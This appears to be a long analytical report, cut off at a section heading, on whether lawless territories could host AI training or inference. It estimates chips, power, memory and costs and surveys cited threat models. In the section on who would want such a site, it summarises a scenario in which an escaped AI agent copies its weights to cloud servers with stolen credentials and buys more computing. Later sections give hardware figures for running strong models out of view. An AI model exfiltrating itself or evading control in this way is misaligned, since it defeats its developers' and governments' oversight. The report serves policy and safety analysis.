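# Whether ungoverned territories could host AI computing at meaningful scale

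## The question, the sites and the units used to measure them

A weakly governed territory is an area where the recognised state does not enforce its law, such as a border strip under a militia, a breakaway region, a war zone, or the back country of a state too poor or too corrupt to police it. Some of these places already host digital businesses that most states would close. The best known are scam compounds, guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficked, run online fraud. Others are cryptocurrency mines, halls of computers that earn digital money by doing calculations that use a lot of electricity. Artificial intelligence also runs in halls of computers, and most proposals for restraining its dangerous uses assume that governments can find those halls and switch them off. Weakly governed territory is a gap in that assumption, and the size of the gap depends on how much electricity,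 hardware and upkeep each kind of AI work needs and how much of each these places can supply.

### Who would want such a site

Fraud groups are the nearest candidates because they already operate in such territories. Ruser (2025), in *Scamland Myanmar*, used satellite images to trace dozens of fortified compounds along the Thai–Myanmar border, and found that they had grown by an average of 13.5 acres a month since Myanmar's 2021 military coup. Much of the groups' work is messaging strangers, which a language model does well. A commercial AI service can refuse such work and close the account. The groups could avoid these controls by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download and run, though they would still need to own or rent the machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes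 that developers cannot recall such a model once it is released, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it where nobody is monitoring.

Another customer might be a developer who can't buy chips because of sanctions or export controls, or one who wants to train a model beyond a limit that governments have agreed on. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), governments could lose track of AI hardware if chips are smuggled, which may leave no formal records, or if states refuse international tracking. Barnett mainly has states in mind, and they can offer a developer more than a militia can, such as a national grid and a cooperative customs service.

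Another case is an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates two of the abilities involved: exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to an outside server, and autonomous replication, in which it creates and maintains further copies of itself (the research group METR has analysed this path as "rogue replication"). *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public information, describes a scenario in which an AI agent obtains extra computing through requests that look legitimate, copies itself to cloud servers with stolen credentials, and pays for more with cryptocurrency earned by reporting software bugs. The agent does all of this on other people's machines. A physical site would probably matter only later, if cloud companies began closing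 the accounts, and the system would then need human partners to build and run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers work published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not yet escape control in a lasting way, though they were improving at the skills involved.

### The kinds of place

"Ungoverned" is a slightly misleading word for these territories. Angel Rabasa of RAND, a US research organisation, told a congressional subcommittee in 2008 that the term does not imply an absence of power structures. It means the state is absent, unable or unwilling to do its job, and warlords, clans or insurgents often do parts of it instead. Lamb (2008), in *Ungoverned Areas and Threats from Safe Havens*, a study for the US Defense Department, concluded that how an area is governed matters more to whether a haven emerges than how much it is governed. Some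 firmly governed states shelter particular illicit groups as a matter of policy. The useful questions for a computing site are who can guarantee its electricity and how long that patron is likely to last.

In a militia-run border zone, the patron is an armed group that has a deal with the ruling authorities. Around the Myanmar town of Myawaddy, militias allied to the ruling junta protect the compounds and share in the proceeds, and the junta tolerates this because it secures the militias' loyalty. Such a zone depends heavily on the neighbouring country for supplies. Thailand has tried to put pressure on the compounds by restricting services, including the electricity that once reached towns such as Shwe Kokko, but Ruser found that the effect was temporary because the operators shifted their supply lines to Hpa-An, a city under junta control.

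A breakaway region has a government, a police force and usually a grid, but little or no international recognition. Transnistria broke away from Moldova in 1992, and no member state of the United Nations recognises it. Russia and a few other states recognise Abkhazia, which left Georgia in the same period. The authorities in these regions can enforce their own laws, so a computing hall would need their consent, and perhaps that of the outside power backing them.

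War zones are the least permanent sites. Myanmar's resistance forces have closed scam centres in the areas they captured, especially near the Chinese border, and most of the operators have moved to land under the junta's influence. A computing site has more to lose than a fraud crew when the front shifts, because transformers and cooling plant are harder to move than laptops.

The remaining candidates are states too weak to enforce their law. Failed states, whose institutions cannot keep order beyond the capital, are at the far end of Rabasa's scale. They have plenty of unpoliced land but generally lack reliable infrastructure. Rabasa saw the same problem with terrorist bases. He reasoned that a territory too undeveloped for government surveillance may also be too undeveloped for terrorists to communicate, move money or travel, and that a completely ungoverned area without those basics would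 hold little appeal.

The types overlap somewhat. By the first half of 2025, Myanmar's scam industry had spread from militia land into areas under the junta's direct control, where the authorities themselves protect it. The tension that Rabasa described is a greater problem for AI than for fraud. According to Ruser, a scam centre needs little more than a rented hotel, computers, electricity, an internet connection and permissive local police. An AI site needs the same things, with far more electricity per square metre, as well as scarce chips, heavy-duty cooling and people who can repair both.

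### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI chip is a processor built to carry out many calculations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide prepared for the US Congress, contrasts GPUs with the ordinary processor in a computer. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard of comparison.

Chips of this class work inside a server, a metal box that supplies them with power, memory and network connections. Nvidia's own model, the DGX H100, holds eight H100s along with two ordinary processors, disks and six power supplies. It is 36 cm high and 90 cm deep, and weighs up to 130 kg. According to *AI Sovereignty* (2026), Nvidia recommends putting no more than four of these servers in a cabinet, or 32 chips. A cluster is a set of servers connected by a network fast enough for them to work together on one job.

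Since chips differ in speed, analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues AI data centres, explains in its *Methodology* that it divides a site's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of one H100, about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. Each operation is one FLOP, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. The H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic and leaves out memory, which often determines whether a model will fit on a machine.

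### Training, fine-tuning and inference

Making a model is very different from using it. In training, a model adjusts its parameters as it works through an enormous amount of text, images or other data. Pre-training, the stage that needs the most computing, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further for a particular purpose. It needs much less computing and sometimes very little data. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples produced by a stronger model.

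Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or actions. A fraud group does inference when it uses a downloaded model to reply to victims, and an escaped AI system does inference whenever it runs. Recent "reasoning" models use more computing for inference because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can then run it. The model is also easy to move, since the weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a single disk. Conventional training spreads one computation over every chip in the cluster, and the chips must keep exchanging results over a very fast network. Separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so they can sit in different buildings or countries.

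### From chips to megawatts

The easiest way to compare sites is by electrical power. A small electric heater draws roughly one kilowatt (kW), and a megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) equates 300 MW with the power used by about 250,000 households, so one megawatt supplies about 800 homes.

Converting a chip count into power demand begins with the server. Nvidia rates the DGX H100 at no more than 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW for each of its eight chips. Nvidia's *HGX H100 PCF Summary* gives a typical draw of 5.6 kW for the board that carries all eight, or 0.7 kW per chip, which is little more than half of the server's maximum. The other processors, memory, network cards and fans account for the rest. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page gets the same total by multiplying chip power by 1.82.

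A site also uses power for cooling and lighting, and loses some in its electrical equipment. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the site's total power divided by its IT power, the power drawn by the computers alone. At a PUE of 1.4, an H100 needs about 1.8 kW, including its share of the rest of the site's power use.

Five sizes of installation, the test loads, then cover the range from one server to the clusters that train leading models.

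| Test load (H100-equivalents) | Eight-chip servers | IT power | Site power at PUE 1.4 | Site power if 1 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 10 kW | about 15 kW | 8 kW |
| 100 | 13 | 130 kW | 180 kW | 100 kW |
| 1,000 | 125 | 1.3 MW | 1.8 MW | 1 MW |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 13 MW | 18 MW | 10 MW |
| Frontier cluster (100,000 or more) | 12,500 or more | 130 MW or more | 180 MW or more | 100 MW or more |

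The last column is included because some authors round the power per chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how inspectors might find hidden AI hardware, uses 1 kW per chip, so its 10 MW facility holds 10,000 H100-equivalents. On the fuller count, 10 MW would support about 5,600. The frontier row is a minimum, and the largest sites operating or under construction are well above it, at more than 1,000 MW in Epoch AI's count.

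The PUE is the least certain part of the 1.8 kW estimate. Epoch AI obtained its 1.4 by averaging two industry figures, 1.44 and 1.35, both for professionally run data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses a government-commissioned estimate that specialised AI facilities in the United States averaged 1.14 in 2023. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) uses the Uptime Institute's average for data centres in general, which was 1.58. With those values, an H100 would draw between 1.5 and 2 kW. An improvised hall in a hot border town is more likely to resemble the ordinary data centre than the specialised one, and could easily have a higher PUE than either.

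Two other corrections roughly offset each other. The 1.8 kW figure excludes the switches and management machines that connect servers in a cluster, for which Epoch AI adds 14 per cent. But data centres typically draw only 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, because some machines are idle or need maintenance. The fuel bill depends on average draw, while the generators and cables must be able to carry the peak.

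The table also assumes that the chips are actual H100s. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, and Epoch AI assumes this improves by a factor of 1.26 each year when it estimates future systems. At that rate, chips three years newer would carry the same test load on half the electricity. A site limited to older chips would need more electricity.

### What "meaningful scale" could mean

The hardest version of the question is whether a lawless territory could host frontier training, which means making a model as capable as the best of its time. Training at the scale shown in the bottom row of the table would require the territory to match some of the largest industrial projects in the world, so the answer will probably be no for a long while.

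Training an older or weaker model is an easier test for a site to meet, and it gets easier every year. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 annually. Work that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,000 in about two years at the slowest rate, or in about seven months at the fastest. At either rate, a site that is too small to matter now may later become large enough.

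Proposed international agreements give some idea of the scale at which specialists would restrict AI computing. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. Those four would ban training outright from 10^24 FLOP in one case, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. A thousand H100s running at their theoretical peak, which real training runs never reach, would pass the lowest limit in about six days and the highest in about sixteen years. The strictest of the four would also require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which fill two servers and draw about 30 kW.

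The third meaning is running many copies of a finished model, which has no natural threshold. For a fraud group, scale is the number of conversations it can hold at once. For an escaped system, it might be survival, which takes only one server, or it might be enough copies to earn money and do research. Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model, if someone built one, could run on a cluster too small for governments to be monitoring. If that is right, the model's ability matters more than the site's size, and the lower rows of the table are no longer the ones to worry about.

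### The order of the assessment

A site can run only what its scarcest input allows. A compound with forty chips can run no more than forty, even with 2 MW of spare electricity, while a 180 kW generator can power only about a hundred of a site's thousand chips. Only some scarce inputs can be replaced, as when diesel generators take over from a failed grid.

An analyst first asks how much hardware frontier training takes and how little will run a strong model. The next question is electricity, including what existing compounds and weak grids deliver, whether the halls and power lines of a cryptocurrency mine would serve, and what off-grid generation costs. The analyst then considers the supply of chips, followed by cooling and skilled repair, and then the internet connection. A site that falls short alone might still contribute to a training run spread over many places, which requires a separate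 calculation. The remaining questions are worth asking only about a workload that passes these checks. They are whether outsiders would notice the site, whether they could do anything about it, and whether its operators would have done better to rent the same computing elsewhere.

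## Estimating what frontier training needs

The number of chips needed for a training run depends on how much arithmetic the run involves, how fast each chip works and how long the developer can wait. The power then follows from the number of chips:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds of training)

site power = chips × power per chip × PUE

The share of peak matters because chips in a cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from their own memory or from one another. The cases below assume 100 days of training at 40 per cent of peak, a reasonable share for a well-run cluster. They also assume 16-bit arithmetic, which uses 16 binary digits for each number. An H100 can do at most 9.89 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second, half the 8-bit speed that defines the H100-equivalent.

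### Three training runs

The largest training run on public record produced Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, one Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, or 3.4 × 10^21 over 100 days. Finishing the run in that time would therefore take about 146,000 chips. At 1.8 kW each, including cooling and other overheads, they would need about 260 MW.

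GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or one twenty-fifth as much. The same calculation gives about 5,850 chips and 10 MW. A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, somewhat larger than GPT-3's in 2020, needs about 146 chips, which would fit in 19 servers, and about 0.25 MW.

The formula also gives the largest run each test load could complete in 100 days. A hundred H100s could perform 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousand 3.4 × 10^24, and ten thousand 3.4 × 10^25, which is more than GPT-4's training used. The strictest training ban among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared starts at 10^24 FLOP. About 290 H100s, drawing half a megawatt, would reach that limit in 100 days.

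### What changes the estimate

Two Epoch AI datasets show how much less power newer chips need for the same computing capacity. In September 2024, xAI's first large site, Colossus 1, had 139 MW of IT power for 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.39 kW each. At the end of 2025, Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses, had 211 MW for about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.84 kW each. At Abilene's rate, and with a PUE of 1.4, the Grok 4 training run would need about 170 MW.

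Lower precision could save as much again. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which double an H100's peak speed. If the cluster still achieved 40 per cent of peak, the largest case would need 73,000 H100s and 130 MW. The real saving is probably smaller, because faster chips spend more of their time waiting for data. If poor networking reduced the cluster to 20 per cent of peak, it would need twice as many chips as estimated.

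The operator of a small site has the most control over how long a training run takes. Spreading a run over a year instead of 100 days cuts the number of chips and the power it needs by a factor of 3.65.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Site power, H100s | Site power, newer chips | Site power, H100s for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 146,000 | 260 MW | 170 MW | 71 MW |
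| 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 5,850 | 10 MW | 7 MW | 2.9 MW |
| 5 × 10^23 | 146 | 260 kW | 170 kW | 71 kW |

Commercial developers avoid very long runs because a model may be out of date before it is finished. Epoch AI found that many runs already exceed 100 days, and it expects run lengths to grow more slowly for this reason. A developer who only wants to pass a fixed level of ability and isn't racing anyone could accept a longer run, but would still have to keep the cluster working for the whole year.

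### Checking the result against Grok 4

Epoch AI's estimate of the electricity used to train Grok 4 implies about half the power in the first row of the table. It starts from 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 102,500 chips running for 100 days. On Epoch AI's figures, each chip averaged about 57 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed, or 29 per cent of its peak 8-bit speed. The formula gave 146,000 chips because it assumed a lower average speed per chip.

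Most of the remaining difference comes from comparing capacity with actual draw. Epoch AI allows 700 watts for each chip, multiplies by 2.03 for the other computing equipment and by a PUE of 1.2, and assumes the cluster draws three-quarters of its maximum on average. The total is 310 gigawatt-hours, an average of 129 MW over 100 days. Without the three-quarters adjustment, the same chips need about 175 MW of capacity, which is the fair comparison with the 260 MW. Both figures are approximate because they rest on an estimate of the run's size that Epoch AI drew largely from xAI's often vague public statements.

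xAI appears to have run Colossus mainly on mobile gas turbines while training Grok 4. A frontier training run can therefore do without a public grid if it has a power station's worth of generators and a steady supply of gas.

### The largest sites

The biggest data centres are now several times larger than the Grok 4 case. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, lists Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2, owned by Musk's company SpaceX, is second at 946 MW. Stargate Abilene is third at 824 MW, slightly more than the average of about 800 MW that San Diego uses. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028 if the company builds everything it has planned.

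These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle could plausibly have between 740 and 1,450 MW. The top two sites could therefore be in the wrong order, but the error is too small to affect a comparison with a site of 5 or 10 MW.

Announcements are less reliable than Epoch AI's estimates. On 29 November Musk wrote that a new link to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US public utility, would give Colossus 2 almost 1,000 MW more. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), the utility has not stated an amount or a date, and the last approval on record was for more than 100 MW.

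Power is also an imperfect measure of computing capacity. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, compared with 820,000 for New Carlisle, which has similar power but a different mix of chips. Even a large company can fall far behind without the best hardware. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses Huawei's Ascend chips and has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 has 1.1 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has about 77,000, roughly half of what the Grok 4 case requires.

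### Cost and construction time

Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a large AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. This includes $26 billion for servers and their network, and $12 billion for buildings, land and electrical works. At that rate, a cluster for the first case would cost about $7 billion with H100s, or a little under $5 billion with newer chips. A cluster for the GPT-4 case would cost $190 million to $280 million, and one for the smallest case $5 million to $7 million.

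The rate comes from very large sites with access to ordinary suppliers, so it is only a rough guide to what a small or illicit buyer would pay. An illicit buyer might save money on the building but would probably pay more for the chips.

Published training costs can make a frontier run look much cheaper than this. Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for training Grok 4 covers only the use of the chips for the length of the run, at about $2 per H100-hour. A company that owns a cluster can spread the purchase cost over several years of other work, but someone who built a site for a single run and then lost it to a raid or a change of patron would bear the full capital cost.

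Electricity is a small part of the cost of running a large AI data centre. In Epoch AI's model of a US site with one gigawatt of IT power, the total annual cost is $8.5 billion, including wear on equipment and the cost of capital. The model assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a PUE of 1.14 and an average load of 71 per cent. On those figures, electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7 per cent of the total, and tripling its price would raise the total by only about 14 per cent. Expensive power would therefore not rule out a site by itself, as long as the power was available. The model assumes a grid connection, and Epoch AI notes that on-site generation would probably make the facility more expensive.

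Construction is fast by the standards of heavy industry. Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build gigawatt-scale sites in two years or less, and the first stage may open much sooner. In Epoch AI's record, Colossus 2 grew from zero in February 2025 to 280,000 H100-equivalents, with 239 MW of IT power, by that October. When Epoch AI has only satellite images, it allows 150 days after the roof is finished for fitting out the interior and installing racks and networks before operation starts. These times come from American projects with experienced contractors, large budgets and early access to chips. A militia-run zone has none of these advantages, and money alone might not make up for their absence.

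### One site, many runs

Training a frontier model may take only part of a 1,000 MW data centre's power, because large sites usually do several jobs at once. Epoch AI estimates that AI's total power demand is split about equally between training, experiments and inference. Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could carry out seven training runs of Grok 4's size at the same time.

Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, made the same comparison with GPT-4, an older model. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, the largest at the time, could complete 23 runs of that size every month, or around 70 in the 90 to 100 days that the original run took. The formula gives a similar number, since the site's roughly 370,000 H100-equivalents were enough for 63 of the 5,850-chip runs in the table.

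Counting only the final training run underestimates the computing a developer needs. Developers also use a great deal of computing to find out which methods are worth scaling up. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, regards such experiments as essential before a long and costly run. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs used less than half of research computing at all three.

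The operators of a hidden site might need fewer experiments if they copied published methods, though the evidence for this is mixed. MiniMax, which was catching up with the leaders, devoted a larger share of its computing to final training runs, but Z.ai did not, and Epoch AI considers three companies too few to settle the matter. The chip counts in the table are best read as the minimum for a group that already has a working training method. A group that had to develop one would need more chips or more time.

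The chips also don't all need to be in one place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that if an agreement banned large training runs, sites of around 5,000 chips each might carry one out jointly. Whether they could depends mainly on the links between sites.

### A rising frontier

Epoch AI estimates that the size of frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The power they draw has grown more slowly, at about 2.2 times a year, because chips have become more efficient and runs have become longer. Computing has also grown faster than power in whole data centres, where the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten. Those rates imply that computing per watt improves by about 40 per cent a year, which matches Epoch AI's separate estimate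 for leading chips.

The largest individual training runs now draw more than 100 MW. Epoch AI and the US research institute EPRI forecast that they will need between 4,000 and 16,000 MW by 2030, though it is not certain that anyone can supply the upper amount. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts Epoch AI's data up to August 2026 and finds that power draw has increased about twentyfold since GPT-3 in 2020, or only around 1.65 times a year. That rate may be low partly because information about recent models is lacking.

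The size of the training runs behind the leading models of 2026 is hard to estimate for the same reason. Grok 4's training run is still the largest known in Epoch AI's summary, more than a year after the model's release, and there have probably been larger ones since. If the fivefold trend held, the largest run of mid-2026 used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. With newer chips, the formula gives 730,000 H100-equivalents and 620 MW of IT power, about two-thirds of Colossus 2. Eight-bit arithmetic could cut that by up to half.

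The trend may overstate how much computing frontier training needs, because the best model at a given time does not always come from the largest training run. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less computing in training than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found better returns in post-training, the further training that follows the first long pass through the data.

A site with a fixed number of chips falls further behind each year as the largest training runs grow. A thousand H100s can do 1/146 of the computation in the Grok 4 run in 100 days. If the largest run grows fivefold in a year, the same chips can do 1/730 of the new one in 100 days.

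### The falling cost of past abilities

A fixed site can still train better models over time as training methods improve. Even at the slowest rate in Barnett's range, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls to a third each year. After three years, a model as good as the original GPT-4 would need one twenty-seventh of the computing, or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 220 H100s and 0.4 MW for 100 days, instead of 5,850 chips and 10 MW. About five months later, the requirement would fall to the smallest case in the table.

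At the fastest rate, sixtyfold a year, a single H100 could by then train a model of Grok 4's ability in about three days, which is hard to believe. The high estimates probably describe short bursts of progress or particular skills, and shouldn't be compounded over several years. At the slow rate, which is a safer basis for planning, a 10 MW site could train such a model by about mid-2028, and a quarter-megawatt site could do so by late 2031. Better chips would bring both dates forward.

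These dates assume that the operator has the improved methods and enough good training data, as well as the chips. Many groups already have the methods and data to train a model at GPT-4's scale. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists more than 30 models trained at that scale, though nearly all came from established companies and laboratories.

A limit on training size therefore goes out of date unless someone keeps revising it. It also matters little to most illicit users, who can download an open-weight model better than the original GPT-4 instead of training one. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has also fallen, by a factor of 9 to 900 per year depending on the level.

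## Estimating the least hardware that runs a strong model

A group that downloads a finished model doesn't need a training cluster, but it does need chips with enough memory. A chip works quickly only on numbers in its own memory, so the model's weights have to fit into the combined memory of the chips that run it. Every conversation in progress takes up more:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory per conversation × number of conversations

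A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, has 500 GB of weights. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB, so a server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB and can easily hold the model. *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*, by the AI hardware research firm SemiAnalysis, gives benchmark results for Kimi K2.6, a model of this size from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on one such server. Other SemiAnalysis figures imply about 1.37 kW per H200 and 1.71 kW per B200, a newer chip. A server with eight chips therefore draws about 11 kW with H200s or 14 kW with B200s. Including cooling, at a PUE of 1.4, the totals are about 15 kW and 19 kW.

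### Working memory

The weights take somewhat more space than the simple multiplication suggests, because developers leave some parts of a model at higher precision. *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, puts the weights of K2.5 at about 550 GB. K2.5 has the same design as K2.6. With the guide's settings, the software can use 92 per cent of the server's memory, which leaves about 480 GB for conversations after the weights and 10 GB of overhead.

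A model handles text as tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. For every token in a conversation, K2.5 stores 576 numbers in working memory for each of its 61 layers, or about 70 KB in total at 16 bits per number. A conversation of 9,000 tokens needs about 0.65 GB, and an AI agent with 100,000 tokens of notes and documents needs 7 GB. The spare 480 GB could hold 68 such agents if the chips divided the working memory between them. A simpler set-up, which keeps a full copy of the working memory on every chip, has room for only eight.

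Counting only the weights is a common mistake. Eight H100s have 640 GB, enough to hold 550 GB of weights, but the same allowances leave less than 4 GB per chip for conversations, which is too little for even one of the long-running agents. This server still counts as the same size as the H200 one in H100-equivalents.

### Why the largest models need so little computing

Most of the leading open-weight models use a design called mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model with 896 experts in a layer, of which 16 work on any one token. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion at a time.

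The next token may use different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. Computing a token takes roughly two operations for each parameter it uses. K3 therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, one twenty-seventh of what it would need if every token used all the parameters. A site running such a model is more likely to be short of memory than of computing speed, so H100-equivalents understate the value to it of chips with a lot of memory.

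### The best open-weight models of late 2026

The strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released in October 2026, publishing the weights in November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with further training, so it is the same size as K3. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long tasks at a computer's command line, compared with 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra.

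*Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), by the chip rental company Spheron, gives 1.56 TB for the weights of K3.1 Pro and reports running the model on one server with eight B300s. The B300 has about twice the memory of an H200, so the server has more than 2 TB. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, widely used open-source software for running models, lists two H200 servers as a tested alternative for K3. Hyperstack, another rental company, ran K3 on 32 older H100s in four servers, which would draw about 41 kW before cooling.

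The table applies the memory rule to K3.1 Pro's main rivals. The parameter counts come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs, and from his later work for Amazon's Ergo. The B300 server's power is an assumption, set slightly above the B200's.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Smallest practical set-up | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB (actual) | 1 B300 server or 2 H200 servers | 15 or 22 kW |
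| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 1 H200 server | 11 kW |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 1 H200 server | 11 kW |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 1 H100 server | 10 kW |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 275 GB | 1 H100 server | 10 kW |

SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for K3. This recommendation is meant for companies that want to serve many customers efficiently, and an operator who only wants the model to work can manage with eight chips.

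### What quantisation costs

Quantisation saves memory by storing a model's weights in fewer bits, but it rounds every weight. The resulting loss of quality at 4 bits is a minor concern for the Kimi models. Moonshot simulated the rounding during the later stages of K3's training so that the model would adapt to it, and released the weights in 4-bit form. The published test scores should therefore already reflect any loss.

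Rounding is riskier when the developer did not prepare the model for it. The loss of quality is usually too small to notice at 8 bits and often still modest at 4, but below about 3 bits quality tends to fall quickly. Performance drops first on long or difficult tasks, so an agent that must get hundreds of steps right in a row would be affected sooner than a chatbot.

### Desktop machines and consumer graphics cards

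Small machines can run large models if the user accepts low speed or lower quality. To produce a token, a machine must read all the weights in use from memory, so the maximum speed for one user, in tokens per second, is the memory bandwidth divided by the size of those weights.

An ordinary desktop computer, for example, reads its main memory at perhaps 80 GB a second. Kimi K2.5 at 1.8 bits per parameter takes up 225 GB and uses about 7 GB of that for each token, so the limit is around 11 tokens a second. A set-up guide quoted in a forum thread under a comment by zeroxfe similarly gives about 10 tokens a second for that version on one 24 GB graphics card with 256 GB of ordinary memory. The guide's advice on larger hardware is careless, however, because it suggests four H200s for the full 630 GB model, and four hold only 564 GB.

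The table gives the same calculation for other machines, with typical memory speeds and rough power figures. Actual speeds will be lower.

| Machine | Model | Weights | Highest speed, one user | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with one 24 GB graphics card | Qwen3.8 27B at 4 bits | 14 GB | 75 tokens/s | 0.5 kW |
| Small desktop, 128 GB shared memory | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at 4 bits | 63 GB | 80 tokens/s | 0.2 kW |
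| Large desktop, 512 GB shared memory | Nemotron 3 Ultra at 4 bits | 275 GB | 30 tokens/s | 0.3 kW |
| Workstation, four 96 GB cards | Nemotron 3 Ultra at 4 bits | 275 GB | 65 tokens/s | 3 kW |
| PC with a 24 GB card and 256 GB of memory | Kimi K2.5 at 1.8 bits | 225 GB | 11 tokens/s | 0.5 kW |

A smaller model can nearly match a large one on some tests and fall far behind on others. SemiAnalysis compares Nemotron 3 Ultra with K3, using the results each developer reported for its own model. Nemotron scores 87 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 93.5 for K3, but only 56 against 88 on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. Nemotron would probably be adequate for conversation, but much less suitable for an agent working alone for hours. These machines also slow down badly with many simultaneous users, so an operator who wants scale would still choose a proper server.

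### One user's speed and a server's total output

A server produces far more text when it works on many conversations at once, because it can read a set of weights from memory once and use it for several of them. Each user then waits longer. In SemiAnalysis's test of K2.6, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, one H200 server gave each user 91 tokens a second when it had four users and about 17 when it had 64.

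The server's total output was about 340 tokens a second in the first case and 1,040 in the second. Treating 91 tokens a second as the server's whole output would underestimate the second total elevenfold. Multiplying 91 by 64 users gives 5,800, more than five times the actual output.

Published totals often count tokens in the prompt as well as the answer. SemiAnalysis gives 1,174.5 tokens a second per chip for the 64-user test, or about 9,400 for the server, but eight-ninths of those are prompt tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 6,083 tokens a second per chip when each user gets 50 tokens a second. That rate covers all the tokens in long coding tasks, so it isn't comparable with an output rate. For a single user, Morph's *InferenceX, explained* cites 220 tokens a second for K3 on B300s.

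Newer chips do much better than H200s. Four B200s can hold K2.6, so a server of eight runs two copies. Together they serve 128 users at 32 tokens a second each and produce about 3,450 tokens a second in total. Shorter prompts also increase output. vLLM (2026) measured 2,816 output tokens a second per chip for DeepSeek-V3.2, a somewhat smaller model, on GB300s with prompts of 2,000 tokens.

Poor configuration can waste most of this throughput. Lambda, a cloud company, ran K3 on two B200 servers with pre-release software and got 298 output tokens a second, or 9.3 for each of 32 users. It had previously got 1,408 tokens a second from K2.6 on one such server. K3 uses 3.25 times as many parameters per token, which would reduce the output to about 870 on two servers. Lambda's result was about two-thirds below that, probably because the software was immature and the model was split between machines.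 Results at an isolated site with few specialists would probably be closer to Lambda's than to SemiAnalysis's.

### Agents and conversations per megawatt

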